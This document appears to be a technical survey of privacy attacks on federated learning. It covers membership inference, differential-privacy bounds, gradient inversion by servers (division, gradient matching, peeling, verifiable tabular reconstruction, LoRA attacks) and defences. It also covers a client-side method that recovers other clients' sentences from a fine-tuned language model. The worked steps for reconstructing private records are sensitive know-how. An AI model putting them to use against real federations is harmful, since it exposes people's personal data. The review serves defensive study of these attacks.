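Gradient ascent raises accuracy by only 3 to 5 points in most cases. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 100 members and 100 non-members, a sample small enough that chance alone could shift accuracy by about 3 points. But the gain appears for every dataset and in both positions, so it is probably real.

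A passive client infers membership less accurately as the number of participants grows. Its accuracy against AlexNet was 89.0 percent with two participants, where it can work out the other's update by subtraction, and 67.2 percent with five. A phone that shares each round with hundreds of others could presumably infer much less.

Later active attacks are stronger. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) measured 64.3 percent for a passive attack on Texas100, 82.6 percent for gradient ascent and 89.7 percent for a newer attack that also manipulates updates. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a malicious server that needs only one reply from the client.

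### Why average accuracy is a weak measure

All these accuracies give equal weight to missing a member and wrongly flagging a non-member, but an attacker who wants to expose someone has to be confident that the person is a member. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. An attack that correctly classifies 80 percent of members and 80 percent of non-members finds 80 members but also flags 1,980 non-members, so fewer than 4 percent of the people it flags are members. Another attack finds only 10 percent of members but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of non-members. It flags ten members and about ten non-members, so about half the people it flags are members, even though its average accuracy across the two groups is only 55 percent.

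Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend reporting the *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of members that the attack finds, at a low *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. They showed how accuracy can mislead using a simple attack that treats records with a low error as members. Its 60 percent accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model came from recognising non-members. It found no members at an FPR of 0.1 percent, and of the 1 percent of records it was most confident were members, only 48 percent were.

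Average accuracy also hides how unevenly the risk falls. An attack that always succeeds against one person in a thousand and guesses about the rest is 50.05 percent accurate. An attack that is right 50.05 percent of the time about everybody has the same accuracy but is useless in practice.

Nasr and colleagues' federated table gives only average accuracies, so it does not show how many people their attacks could have named with confidence.

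### Recent federated results at low false-positive rates

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks that follow the model across rounds, some run by the server and some by a client. Ten clients with similar CIFAR-100 data trained for up to 100 rounds. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attacks identified between 2.2 and 12.4 percent of the records that were in the training data.

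The ranking of the attacks depended on the measure. Bai and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. The attack with the lowest AUC, 0.65, found 10.5 percent of members, while another with an AUC of 0.80 found 2.2 percent.

The risk was much greater when clients held different mixes of classes. In the most uneven split, the strongest attack identified 76 percent of members at the same FPR. A consortium of specialised hospitals may resemble this case more than the even split. However, the undefended model in the main experiment classified only 46 percent of test images correctly, and a model that generalised better might leak less.

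A 2025 red-teaming event run by NIST, the US standards institute, provided a test on genetic data. Four clients trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was a malicious server that could query each client's model and had help from one client. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) combined seven attack models with the model's error on the record and compared the result with a simplified version of Carlini and colleagues' LiRA attack. LiRA tests whether the error on a record is more typical of models trained with the record or without it.

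The table gives the TPR at an FPR of at most 1 percent. A smaller ε means stronger differential privacy.

| Protection | Combined attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| ε = 200 | 30.8% | 0% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% |

With weak protection, the simplified LiRA failed completely but the combined attack still found nearly a third of members, so a defender who had tested only the simplified LiRA would have thought the model was safe.

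These percentages are based on 13 members of one client's training set, so each member counts for 7.7 percentage points. Finding none of the 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent. The client's model had also trained for 100 epochs, which encourages memorisation.

### How clipping and noise limit the attack

The standard method for differential privacy first *clips* each contribution u, which may be one record's gradient or one client's whole update, so that its length is at most C:

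ū = u × min(1, C/‖u‖)

With C = 2, the contribution (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). The method then sums the clipped contributions and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter. Clipping keeps any one contribution small enough for the noise to mask.

The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one contribution. For every set S of possible outcomes of the training procedure M,

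P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. The guarantee weakens with each round, so ε must cover all of training.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the outcomes that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of S is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

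TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) states this bound for any test the attacker uses. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and an FPR of 1 percent, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 1 percent, or about 2.7 percent. For each member identified, the attacker runs a substantial risk of wrongly flagging someone who was never in the data.

The cap loosens quickly as ε grows. At the same FPR, it is 7.4 percent for ε = 2 and 55 percent for ε = 4, and above about ε = 4.6 it no longer limits the attack. The ε = 10 models in the soybean test therefore resisted the attacks better than their guarantee required, and a stronger attack might do better.

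Differential privacy limits average accuracy much less tightly. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the definition is equivalent to two limits on the false positive and false negative rates. At ε = 1, these limits still allow 73 percent accuracy, but only at an FPR of 27 percent.

The same problem affects guarantees that limit only the difference between TPR and FPR. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example in which a limit of 0.10 on that difference would allow a TPR of 10.1 percent at an FPR of 0.1 percent. A finer analysis of the same noise lowers the maximum TPR at that FPR to 0.92 percent.

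The bound also helps in judging claims that an attack defeats differential privacy. Deng and colleagues state that their attack on language models remains effective under strong differential privacy. The attack cannot be nearly 100 percent accurate against uploads that satisfy ε = 1 for each record. Either its accuracy falls well below 100 percent, or the guarantee is weaker than ε = 1 or does not cover what the server reads.

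### Whose data the guarantee covers and who adds the noise

*Record-level* privacy hides whether one record was in a client's dataset. The client clips each record's gradient during training and adds noise at every step. *Client-level* privacy hides whether a client took part, by clipping its whole update. For phones, client-level privacy is usually more meaningful because each phone's dataset consists of one person's messages.

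Record-level privacy can protect a person less than the stated ε implies if that person has several records. The hospital database used in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025) contains 546,028 admissions of about 223,000 patients. If each admission is one record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per admission weakens to ε = 5 for a patient with five admissions, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 148.

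Client-level privacy, however, needs many clients, because the same noise added to the sum of their updates is 200 times smaller in an average over 1,000 phones than in one over five hospitals.

Adding noise to the aggregate at the server protects the broadcasts against curious clients, but the server still receives each update without noise and can attack it. If each client adds enough noise to protect its own upload, it is also protected against the server. This holds even if the server has altered the model, provided that the client always clips its update and adds noise, regardless of the parameters it receives.

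The drawback is that the aggregate contains every client's noise. With 100 clients, the average contains ten times as much noise as it would if the server added the same amount once. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) avoids this by combining the two techniques. Each client needs to add only a share of the noise, because secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum.

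### The cost in accuracy

On the soybean data, adding enough noise for a useful privacy guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. de Carvalho Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training and reached about 93 percent accuracy without noise. With ε = 200, accuracy was 83 to 85 percent when clients made one or five local passes per round, and about 80 percent with twenty. With ε = 10, which stopped the attacks, accuracy was between 16 and 47 percent, where guessing among the four colours would give 25.

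Performance also fell sharply in other small federations. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) applied client-level privacy to several small tabular datasets. On one of them, Sonar, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.74 to 0.40 at the strictest settings. The share of updates that were clipped hardly changed, which suggests that the noise was the main cause.

*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) reports more optimistic results. Its method gives each client a separate privacy guarantee and needs about twice the usual noise, but its accuracy approached that of other private methods as ε rose from 2 to 10. The comparison does not show how much accuracy those other methods had already lost to noise.

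When all ten clients in Bai and colleagues' experiment used record-level clipping and noise, test accuracy fell by 16 percentage points from only 46 percent. One attack still found 46.8 percent of members at an FPR of 0.1 percent. By the bound above, such a result would require an ε of at least about 6, so the clients lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for a weak privacy guarantee.

Bai and colleagues' own defence, CoFedMID, reduced that attack to 0.6 percent, with a loss of 4 points. Its clients train on only some of their classes in each round and add noise that cancels in the aggregate. It also worked when the attacker targeted the defenders' combined model instead of their individual ones, but it has no formal bound, so a better attack could still succeed.

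## A server reconstructs training images from one client's upload

In *gradient inversion*, the attacker reconstructs a client's training records from only the client's update, whereas membership inference requires a record to test. The attacker is usually the server, because it receives each client's upload separately. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to early work by Phong and colleagues on shallow networks.

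### Dividing one gradient by another

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further parameter, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let c be the rate at which the error changes with z. Raising b raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is c. Raising w₁ raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is c × x₁. Each weight's gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the matching input value, and division recovers the input:

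x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

If the input is (0.2, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.4, the weight gradients are (0.08, 0.20). The server recovers the input by dividing each uploaded weight gradient by the bias gradient, which gives 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 and 0.20/0.4 = 0.5. If the client instead uploads its parameter changes after one training step, all three gradients are multiplied by the same learning rate, which cancels in the division.

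This calculation no longer recovers either record if the batch contains a second one. Suppose the second record is (0.9, 0.1) and adds 0.1 to the bias gradient, and so (0.09, 0.01) to the weight gradients. The server receives only the totals, 0.5 and (0.17, 0.21), and dividing them gives (0.34, 0.42). Contributions can also have opposite signs. If the second record had contributed −0.3 to the bias gradient, the result would have been (−1.9, 1.7), which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

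Many networks follow such a layer with a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative values of z with zero. A record that makes z negative has no effect on the error through that neuron, so it adds nothing to the neuron's gradients. If only one record in the batch makes z positive, the division still recovers that record exactly.

### Searching for an input with the same gradient

Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, where the division does not apply directly. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), by Zhu, Liu and Han, introduced a more general method, *gradient matching*. The attacker starts with random noise as a dummy image, plus a guess at its label, and computes the gradient that they would have produced in the broadcast model. It compares this with the client's gradient, changes the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats:

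x̂ = argmin over x′ of ‖∇_w L(w, x′) − g‖²

Here w is the list of broadcast parameters, g is the gradient the server received, and x′ is the dummy image. As in an evasion attack, the server changes the input while keeping the parameters fixed.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of difference to one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Guo and colleagues credit this change with much better reconstructions, even of ImageNet photographs.

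Very different inputs can have nearly the same gradient, so the attacker also needs an *image prior*, a preference for inputs that look like real pictures. A simple prior penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. A stronger one uses an image generator G, trained on similar pictures, that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The attacker then searches over z instead of over the pixels:

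ẑ = argmin over z of d(∇_w L(w, G(z)), g) + R(z)

where d is either measure of difference and R penalises unlikely values of z. The result usually looks realistic, but some of its detail may come from the generator and not from the client's image.

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) ran five gradient-matching attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Four attacks scored between 0.38 and 0.50, and CI-Net, which uses a generative network, scored 0.99. Ren and Zhang chose sigmoid activations for the classifier because sigmoid makes these attacks easier.

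### Removing solved records to expose others

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the exact division to whole batches. The attack recovers the records that some neuron isolates, subtracts their contributions from the upload, and looks for neurons that now isolate one of the remaining records.

In the two-record example, suppose a second neuron responds only to (0.2, 0.5). The server recovers that record by division and runs it through its own copy of the model. It finds that the record contributed 0.4 to the first neuron's bias gradient and (0.08, 0.20) to its weight gradients. Subtracting these from 0.5 and (0.17, 0.21) leaves 0.1 and (0.09, 0.01), and dividing again gives the other record, (0.9, 0.1).

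Earlier attacks that relied on isolated records could not isolate a record in the middle of the others, because each neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary and responds only to records on one side. With one feature and records at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a threshold can isolate only 1 or 5. Once the server subtracts those two, 2 and 4 are at the ends and can be isolated next. The same repeated subtraction decodes *Luby transform codes*, which protect a message against lost pieces by sending many combinations of its parts.

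Subtraction only works if the recovered record is genuine, since subtracting a blend of two records would corrupt every later step. The server also needs the record's label to compute its contribution. A single test settles both. If a candidate is a real record with label y, and neuron j isolates it, the neuron's bias gradient must be

c_j = (1/B) × (Σ_k p_k J_kj − J_yj)

where B is the batch size, p_k is the probability the model gives to class k for this candidate, and J_kj is how much the score for class k changes with the neuron's z. The server can compute everything except y, so it tries every label.

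Suppose there are two classes, B is 2, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their J values are 1 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.4, so the bias gradient should be −0.3 for the first label or 0.7 for the second. If the uploaded gradient is 0.7, the server accepts the candidate with the second label. If it is 0.5, neither label fits and the server rejects the candidate. A blend of records could pass by coincidence at one neuron, but several neurons often isolate the same record, and then the same label must fit at all of them. In the experiments, every recovered record had the correct label.

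### How much of a batch the attack recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The client computed one gradient on one batch and uploaded it. The table gives the percentage of records that an honest-but-curious server recovered at three batch sizes. HARUS contains phone sensor readings, MNIST and EMNIST contain handwritten characters, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

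| Dataset | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| SVHN | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| HARUS | 100.0 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| EMNIST | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The paper's headline claim of 94 to 100 percent recovery for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for only two of the eight datasets. The result is still a large advance. The paper reports that an earlier single-round attack by a malicious server recovered only about half of a batch of 100, and that the best earlier passive attack recovered about 65 records on a network of the same width.

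An unaltered network isolates some records because its neurons differ widely in how many records they respond to. Some have weights that align with the average image and respond to almost everything, while others respond only to a few unusual images. If each neuron instead responded to a random half of the records, the chance that it responded to exactly one of 100 would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

The server recovers those unusual images first. In one run with a batch of 256, the attack removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stalled after a total of 61. The images it recovered early were visibly darker and less typical than the rest. In a hospital's data, the patients most at risk would presumably be those with unusual values.

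### A malicious server sets the thresholds

A malicious server can recover larger batches by changing the biases before it broadcasts the model. Each bias sets how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be before the neuron responds, which determines how many records the neuron responds to. If every neuron isolated one record, many would isolate the same unusual ones and the rest would stay hidden. The server instead mixes neurons that respond to different numbers of records, in proportions based on the theory of Luby codes. In the simplest form, half the neurons respond to two records, a sixth to three, a twelfth to four, and only a few to one. The version used in the attack has more single-record neurons to start the recovery and some neurons that respond to many records to sustain it.

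The server can set the biases using its own batch of similar data. Suppose a neuron's weighted sums for four of the server's records are 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4. With a bias of −1.3, the neuron activates for only the first two, and probably for a similar share of the client's records.

With such a batch, the server recovered 98.7 percent of 350 CIFAR-10 images, 99.7 percent of 400 EMNIST characters and all of 512 HARUS records. Recovery fell with larger batches, to 69 percent of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 47 percent of 1,024. The server's batch came from the test portion of the same dataset, so it closely resembled the client's data.

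A second variant needs no data. It estimates the thresholds by assuming that input values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are mostly unrelated to each other. It recovered 98 percent of 300 ImageNet images but only 11 percent of 300 HARUS records, probably because sensor readings don't fit these assumptions well. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test whether a client could notice the altered biases.

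### Table rows that the attacker can verify

A person can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a reconstructed table row with an age of 43 and an income of 52,000 looks plausible whether or not it is correct. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an attack on tabular data that also checks its own results. The attack requires a malicious server and takes several rounds.

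The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, which cuts the data into parallel slices. It also sets the later layers so that each neuron affects the output at the same rate for every record. The server divides each neuron's gradient by this rate, then subtracts one neuron's result from its neighbour's. The contributions of records that activate both neurons cancel out, leaving only those of records in the slice between the two neurons' boundaries.

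An empty slice gives zero, but a slice with one or more records gives a list of non-zero numbers. To tell whether a slice holds one record or several, the server divides it further in the next round and changes the model's last layer so that each record contributes with a different weight.

If a slice holds only the record (0.2, 0.5), with weight 0.4 in one round and 0.3 in the next, the results are (0.08, 0.20) and (0.06, 0.15), which are multiples of each other. If the slice also holds (0.9, 0.1), with weights 0.1 and then 0.2, the results are (0.17, 0.21) and (0.24, 0.17), which are not multiples of each other. More generally, the server checks whether it can rebuild the earlier result from those of the new, narrower slices. Diana and colleagues prove that this is possible only when each new slice holds at most one record, provided that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.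 The server then divides the result by the bias gradient to obtain the record.

The researchers tested the attack on ACS Income, a set of income records, with a client that used all of its 2,048 records in each step. The attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, with no false ones, and could confirm the whole set in the twelfth. An earlier attack from the same group needed 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew how close together the records lay. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were which.

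The server also recovers the value the model is learning to predict, such as the person's income. It needs to know only the range of each column and, unlike the better version of the peeling attack, needs no similar data. But the same client must stay available for a dozen rounds and train on the same records each time, which is more likely for an organisation than for a phone.

### Images from a partly frozen transformer

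Organisations often start from a published model and train only a small addition to it. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of narrow matrices beside them. This shrinks the upload, which might be expected to protect the client. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) attacks a small vision transformer for which LoRA reduces the upload from about 21 million numbers to 3.5 million or fewer.

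The attack uses gradient matching with an image generator. With the unmodified model, many reconstructions had the right patches in the wrong places because the gradients contained little information about position. The server therefore specifies a model with trainable position vectors in every layer. Each vector belongs to one patch of the image, so its gradient helps the attacker put that patch in the right place.

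For a single CIFAR-10 image, the added vectors raised the SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. With four images per batch, it rose from 0.13 to 0.63, but with 16 or 32 the improvement was small. The attack also worked on larger images, with scores of 0.59 for faces and 0.72 for cars.

Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it tells the clients about the added vectors and does not tamper with training. But the server does more than analyse what it receives, since it adds parameters in order to read their gradients. Clients would have little reason to object, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with the vectors (97.8 percent) than without them (97.7 percent). A client that wants to guard against this attack needs to consider both how many parameters it uploads and what each trainable part of the model reveals.

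### Do the attacks work under realistic conditions?

A common objection to this research is that the attacks succeed only in artificially easy settings, with small batches, one local training step, known labels or an untrained network. Wang and Su (2026), who propose a defence in *TIP*, concede that some of the settings they used to help the attacker may be unrealistic. The three attacks differ in how far they depend on each condition:

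| Condition | Peeling | Verifiable attack | LoRA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Up to 128 passively, several hundred actively | 2,048 over 11 rounds | 1 to 4 for good images |
| Local steps | 1 | 1 in the main tests | 1; poor images with 2 to 8 |
| Labels | Recovered | Recovered | Assumed known |
| Network | Random weights, or biases set by the server | Weights set by the server | Pretrained on ImageNet |

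The objection about small batches no longer applies to attacks on fully connected networks. The objection about labels is also weak, because two of the attacks recover the labels, and Badiya and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can often read them from the last layer's gradient.

The single local step is a more serious limitation. A FedAvg upload can combine gradients from hundreds of steps, each at different parameters. The peeling attack must compute a record's exact contribution and subtract it, which the server can't do when it receives only the combined result. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave this case to future work.

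Badiya and colleagues tested clients that held 16 images and took between two and eight steps. Their added vectors raised the SSIM from about 0.08 to between 0.22 and 0.24. An older attack without a generator scored 0.30 or more in the same tests, although the new one did better on a measure of perceived similarity. All of these SSIM scores are far below the 0.79 for a single image and a single step.

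Whether the network has been trained matters mainly for passive attacks, because a malicious server can send whatever parameters it likes in any round. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's abstract refers to an "honestly trained network", but their passive tests use a first layer with random weights, as in the first round of training from scratch. Training changes which records each neuron responds to, and the gradients shrink as the model learns the records. The peeling attack might still work later in training, but the experiments do not show this.

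The peeling attack also requires the model's first layer to be fully connected, which is normal for tabular data but unusual for images. The paper does not extend the attack to convolutional layers. Its calculations also use 64-bit numbers, while ordinary training uses 32 bits or fewer. At lower precision, rounding errors could make it harder to confirm a record and could build up over repeated subtractions.

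In principle, a server could apply the peeling attack to the aggregate that secure aggregation reveals, without seeing any single client's upload. If ten clients each compute one gradient on 12 records, the properly weighted sum of those gradients is the gradient of a single batch of 120. The server would not learn which client held which record.

The most exposed clients are therefore organisations that train a simple network on tabular data and upload after every step. A phone that runs many local steps on a convolutional network or transformer is much safer from a passive server.

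### Adding noise to the upload

Clients can defend against this by perturbing their updates before uploading them. Badiya and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the gradient, which reduced the SSIM of their attack's reconstructions from 0.79 to 0.03. A tenth of that noise reduced it to 0.31. Clipping the whole gradient without adding noise left it at 0.77, since clipping does not change the gradient's direction. Clipping also would not stop a server from dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient to recover the layer's input, because both gradients shrink by the same factor.

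The noise also lowers the model's accuracy, so recent defences try to place it where it does less harm. NODE, Ren and Zhang's method, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The client draws random noise, removes the part along the gradient, and scales the rest so that the upload has a fixed cosine similarity α with the true gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4) and α = 0.2, a possible upload is (−16.6, 18.7). This upload is mostly noise, but its component along the true gradient is still (3, 4), so training still moves in the right direction on average.

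Ren and Zhang simulated three clients that each took one step on 16 images. On CIFAR-10, NODE with α = 0.2 lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 90.3 percent and reduced the SSIM of reconstructions by CI-Net, the strongest attack, from 0.99 to 0.24. With α = 0.1, accuracy was 89.3 percent and SSIM was 0.08. Ordinary noise that protected the images about as well as NODE with α = 0.2 reduced accuracy to 85.1 percent. Results on chest X-rays were similar.

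However, all five attacks were standard ones that look for images whose gradient matches the upload, and under NODE the correct images' gradient does not match it. An attacker who knows the defence would instead look for images whose gradient has a cosine of exactly α with the upload. This is a strong clue, because two unrelated directions among ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. The attacker also knows that the true gradient is α times as long as the upload.

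This fixed length also contradicts Ren and Zhang's claim that NODE gives the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary noise. Suppose adding one record changes the length of the gradient from 5 to 6. With α = 0.2, the upload has a length of exactly 25 without the record and exactly 30 with it. Anyone who knows these two possible lengths can tell with certainty whether the record was included, which differential privacy rules out.

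A malicious server could also send a client the same model several times. If the client always uses all its data, each upload contains the same gradient with fresh noise, and averaging the uploads cancels much of the noise. At α = 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, so averaging 24 uploads would reduce it to about the gradient's length. In Ren and Zhang's tests, noise of that length barely hindered CI-Net, which still reached an SSIM of 0.96. Clients that draw a new random batch each time would make this attack harder.

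TIP, the defence by Wang and Su, is more selective. The client picks the 10 percent of channels in each convolutional layer that matter most to the model's predictions, then adds noise to the fine detail, or high frequencies, of their weights. Wang and Su tested two attacks on single images and averaged the results over ten images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, TIP reduced the SSIM from 0.37 to 0.01 for one attack and from 0.57 to 0.04 for the other. Adding noise to all the parameters protected the images almost as well, but the model learned more slowly than with TIP.

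Neither attack accounted for how TIP works. An attacker that did could ignore the channels likely to contain noise and match the gradient on the other 90 percent. It could find the noisy channels by running the same selection procedure on similar images of its own. Wang and Su themselves note that attackers have recovered data from updates in which most values were missing.

Guo and colleagues change what the client uploads instead of adding noise to it. In their system, a second network generates most of the classifier's parameters from a private list of numbers, and the client uploads only the second network's parameters. The server never receives the private list or the classifier's final layer, which it would need to run a dummy image through the client's model and compare gradients. To use gradient matching, it would have to estimate both along with the image.

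## A client recovers other clients' sentences from the broadcast model

A client never sees another client's upload, but it can subtract its own update from the change between two broadcasts to get the average of the other clients' updates, and only the average. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) shows that this average can reveal whole sentences when the clients fine-tune a language model. The attack addresses the main weakness of *DAGER* (2024), an earlier server-side method.

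### Testing which words fit a gradient

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The list's length, d, is the model's *hidden dimension*, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. Each attention layer starts by multiplying its inputs by weight matrices. Each column of the gradient for such a matrix is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, a property that Deng and colleagues' membership test also uses. In the first layer, the inputs are the embeddings of the batch's tokens, so the columns for a batch of b tokens span at most b dimensions. If b is smaller than d, the server can check every token in the vocabulary and keep only those whose embeddings lie in that span. Unlike the membership test, this search doesn't need a candidate record.

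Suppose the hidden dimension is three and a client trains on two tokens, "rent" with embedding (1, 0, 1) and "due" with embedding (0, 1, 1). The server might receive the columns (2, 1, 3), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 3, 3). In each column, the third number is the sum of the other two, so all three columns lie in one plane. The embeddings of "rent" and "due" lie in that plane too, but "cat", with embedding (1, 1, 1), does not, so the server rules it out. A token at (1, 1, 2) would pass this test even though the client never trained on it, but such coincidences are very unlikely in hundreds of dimensions.

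If the client had also trained on "cat", the columns would normally span all three dimensions, and every token in the vocabulary would pass. The same happens in a real model once the batch has as many tokens as the model has dimensions.

The server still has to put the tokens in order. In GPT-2, the input to the second attention layer at each position depends on that token and all the tokens before it. The server extends a partial sentence with each remaining token and keeps the extensions that pass the span test on the second layer's gradient. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, testing against the first layer's gradient cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and testing against the second layer's gradient left only the correct 32.

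On film reviews, text reconstructed from GPT-2 had a word overlap with the originals of 98 percent for batches of 32, but only 3 percent for batches of 64. With LLaMA-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, the overlap was still 99.7 percent for batches of 128. Larger models therefore leak more text to this attack.

### Recovering sentences and subtracting them

The average a client can compute usually contains too many tokens for the span test. Four clients with 32 sentences of 16 tokens each contribute 2,048 tokens, far more than a small model's hidden dimension. Shrikanth and colleagues therefore recover a few sentences, subtract their gradients from the average, and search what remains, much as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack does with images. The attacker follows the protocol and does this offline, so nobody can notice it.

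The attacker begins by listing the tokens that the other clients used. In many models, the gradient for the input embeddings has a separate row for each token, and a row is non-zero only if its token occurs in the training text. McMahan and colleagues described this leak in their 2016 footnote, and averaging over clients does not remove it. In one test with 921 distinct tokens, the attack found 866 and listed no wrong ones.

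It then assembles these tokens into candidate sentences with a *beam search*, which extends partial sentences one token at a time and keeps the best few at each step. The first part of a new token's score is the probability the language model assigns it. The second part, without which the attack recovered nothing, comes from the gradient of the model's output layer. Each token's row in that gradient contains a sum of the model's internal states just before that token occurred, so if a partial sentence is right, its internal state should resemble the row of the token that comes next.

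Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one by computing the gradient it would have produced. Suppose the average covers four sentences, so that each contributes a quarter of its gradient, and the candidate is "The clinic moved her appointment". The numbers for three of its words might be:

| Word | Candidate's own gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| clinic | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.1) |
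| moved | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| the | (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.2) |

"Clinic" and "moved" match at a scale of 0.25. "The" matches at no scale because it also occurs in another sentence. The attack accepts a candidate if at least three words match at the same scale and one of them is near the end, which prevents it from accepting half a sentence. If "her" also matches at 0.25, the candidate passes.

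The attacker now subtracts a quarter of the candidate's gradient from the average. For "the", this leaves (−0.2, 0.1), which comes entirely from the other sentence and can help confirm it. In a test with 128 sentences, the first pass recovered 51, and seven more passes recovered another 49.

The check also uses the first feed-forward layer, which lets the attack work even when the tokens outnumber the hidden dimension. In *parallel-residual* models, such as Pythia and GPT-J, this layer processes each token without information from its neighbours. The attacker can therefore compute the layer's values for every token on the list and solve a system of linear equations for each token's share of the gradient. The solution is unique only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the layer's width, which is four times the hidden dimension in these models. In Pythia-160M, the smallest model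 in the experiments, the 921 distinct tokens among the 2,048 are well below the limit of 3,072.

### How many sentences the attack recovers

Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, with hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The text came from film reviews (SST-2), Enron emails and medical papers (PubMed). Between 4 and 32 clients contributed 8 to 128 sentences each.

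In the headline result, the attack recovered up to 80.2 percent of sentences exactly, from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Its precision was 100 percent, meaning that every sentence it accepted was correct. The 80.2 percent presumably comes from the GPT-J run with 16 clients, each with 64 sentences of 16 tokens, because that is the only main configuration with exactly four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension.

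The results for Pythia-160M, with sentences of 16 tokens, show how recovery declines as the average covers more text:

| Sentences in the average | Tokens relative to d | Film reviews | Emails | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 times | 100 (78%) | 123 (96%) | 117 (91%) |
| 512 | 10.7 times | 42 (8%) | 48 (9%) | 76 (15%) |

Sixteen tokens are only about a dozen English words, but that is enough to reveal personal details. The text recovered from the emails included a street address and phone numbers. With 32 emails from four clients, the attack recovered every text of up to 48 tokens, but recovery dropped sharply at 96. Precision fell to 80 percent at 64 tokens and 67 percent at 96, so an attacker could no longer trust every accepted sentence at those lengths.

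The attack took between 11 and 19 minutes on a single graphics processor for 64 sentences of 16 tokens on the two Pythia models.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that *DAGER* and two other methods recovered no sentence exactly, even when the number of tokens was below the hidden dimension. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the span test cannot find the last token of a sentence when the model is learning to predict the next one. That token is never used as an input for a prediction, so a reconstruction that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure. The more important advance is in cases where the number of tokens exceeds the hidden dimension and the span test no longer distinguishes between tokens.

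The paper is a November 2026 preprint with public code, and its results still need independent replication. Antipov (2026) repeats the main figures in *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам*, an early report in the Russian security press, and cautions that they come from experiments, not a confirmed data theft.

### What the attack requires

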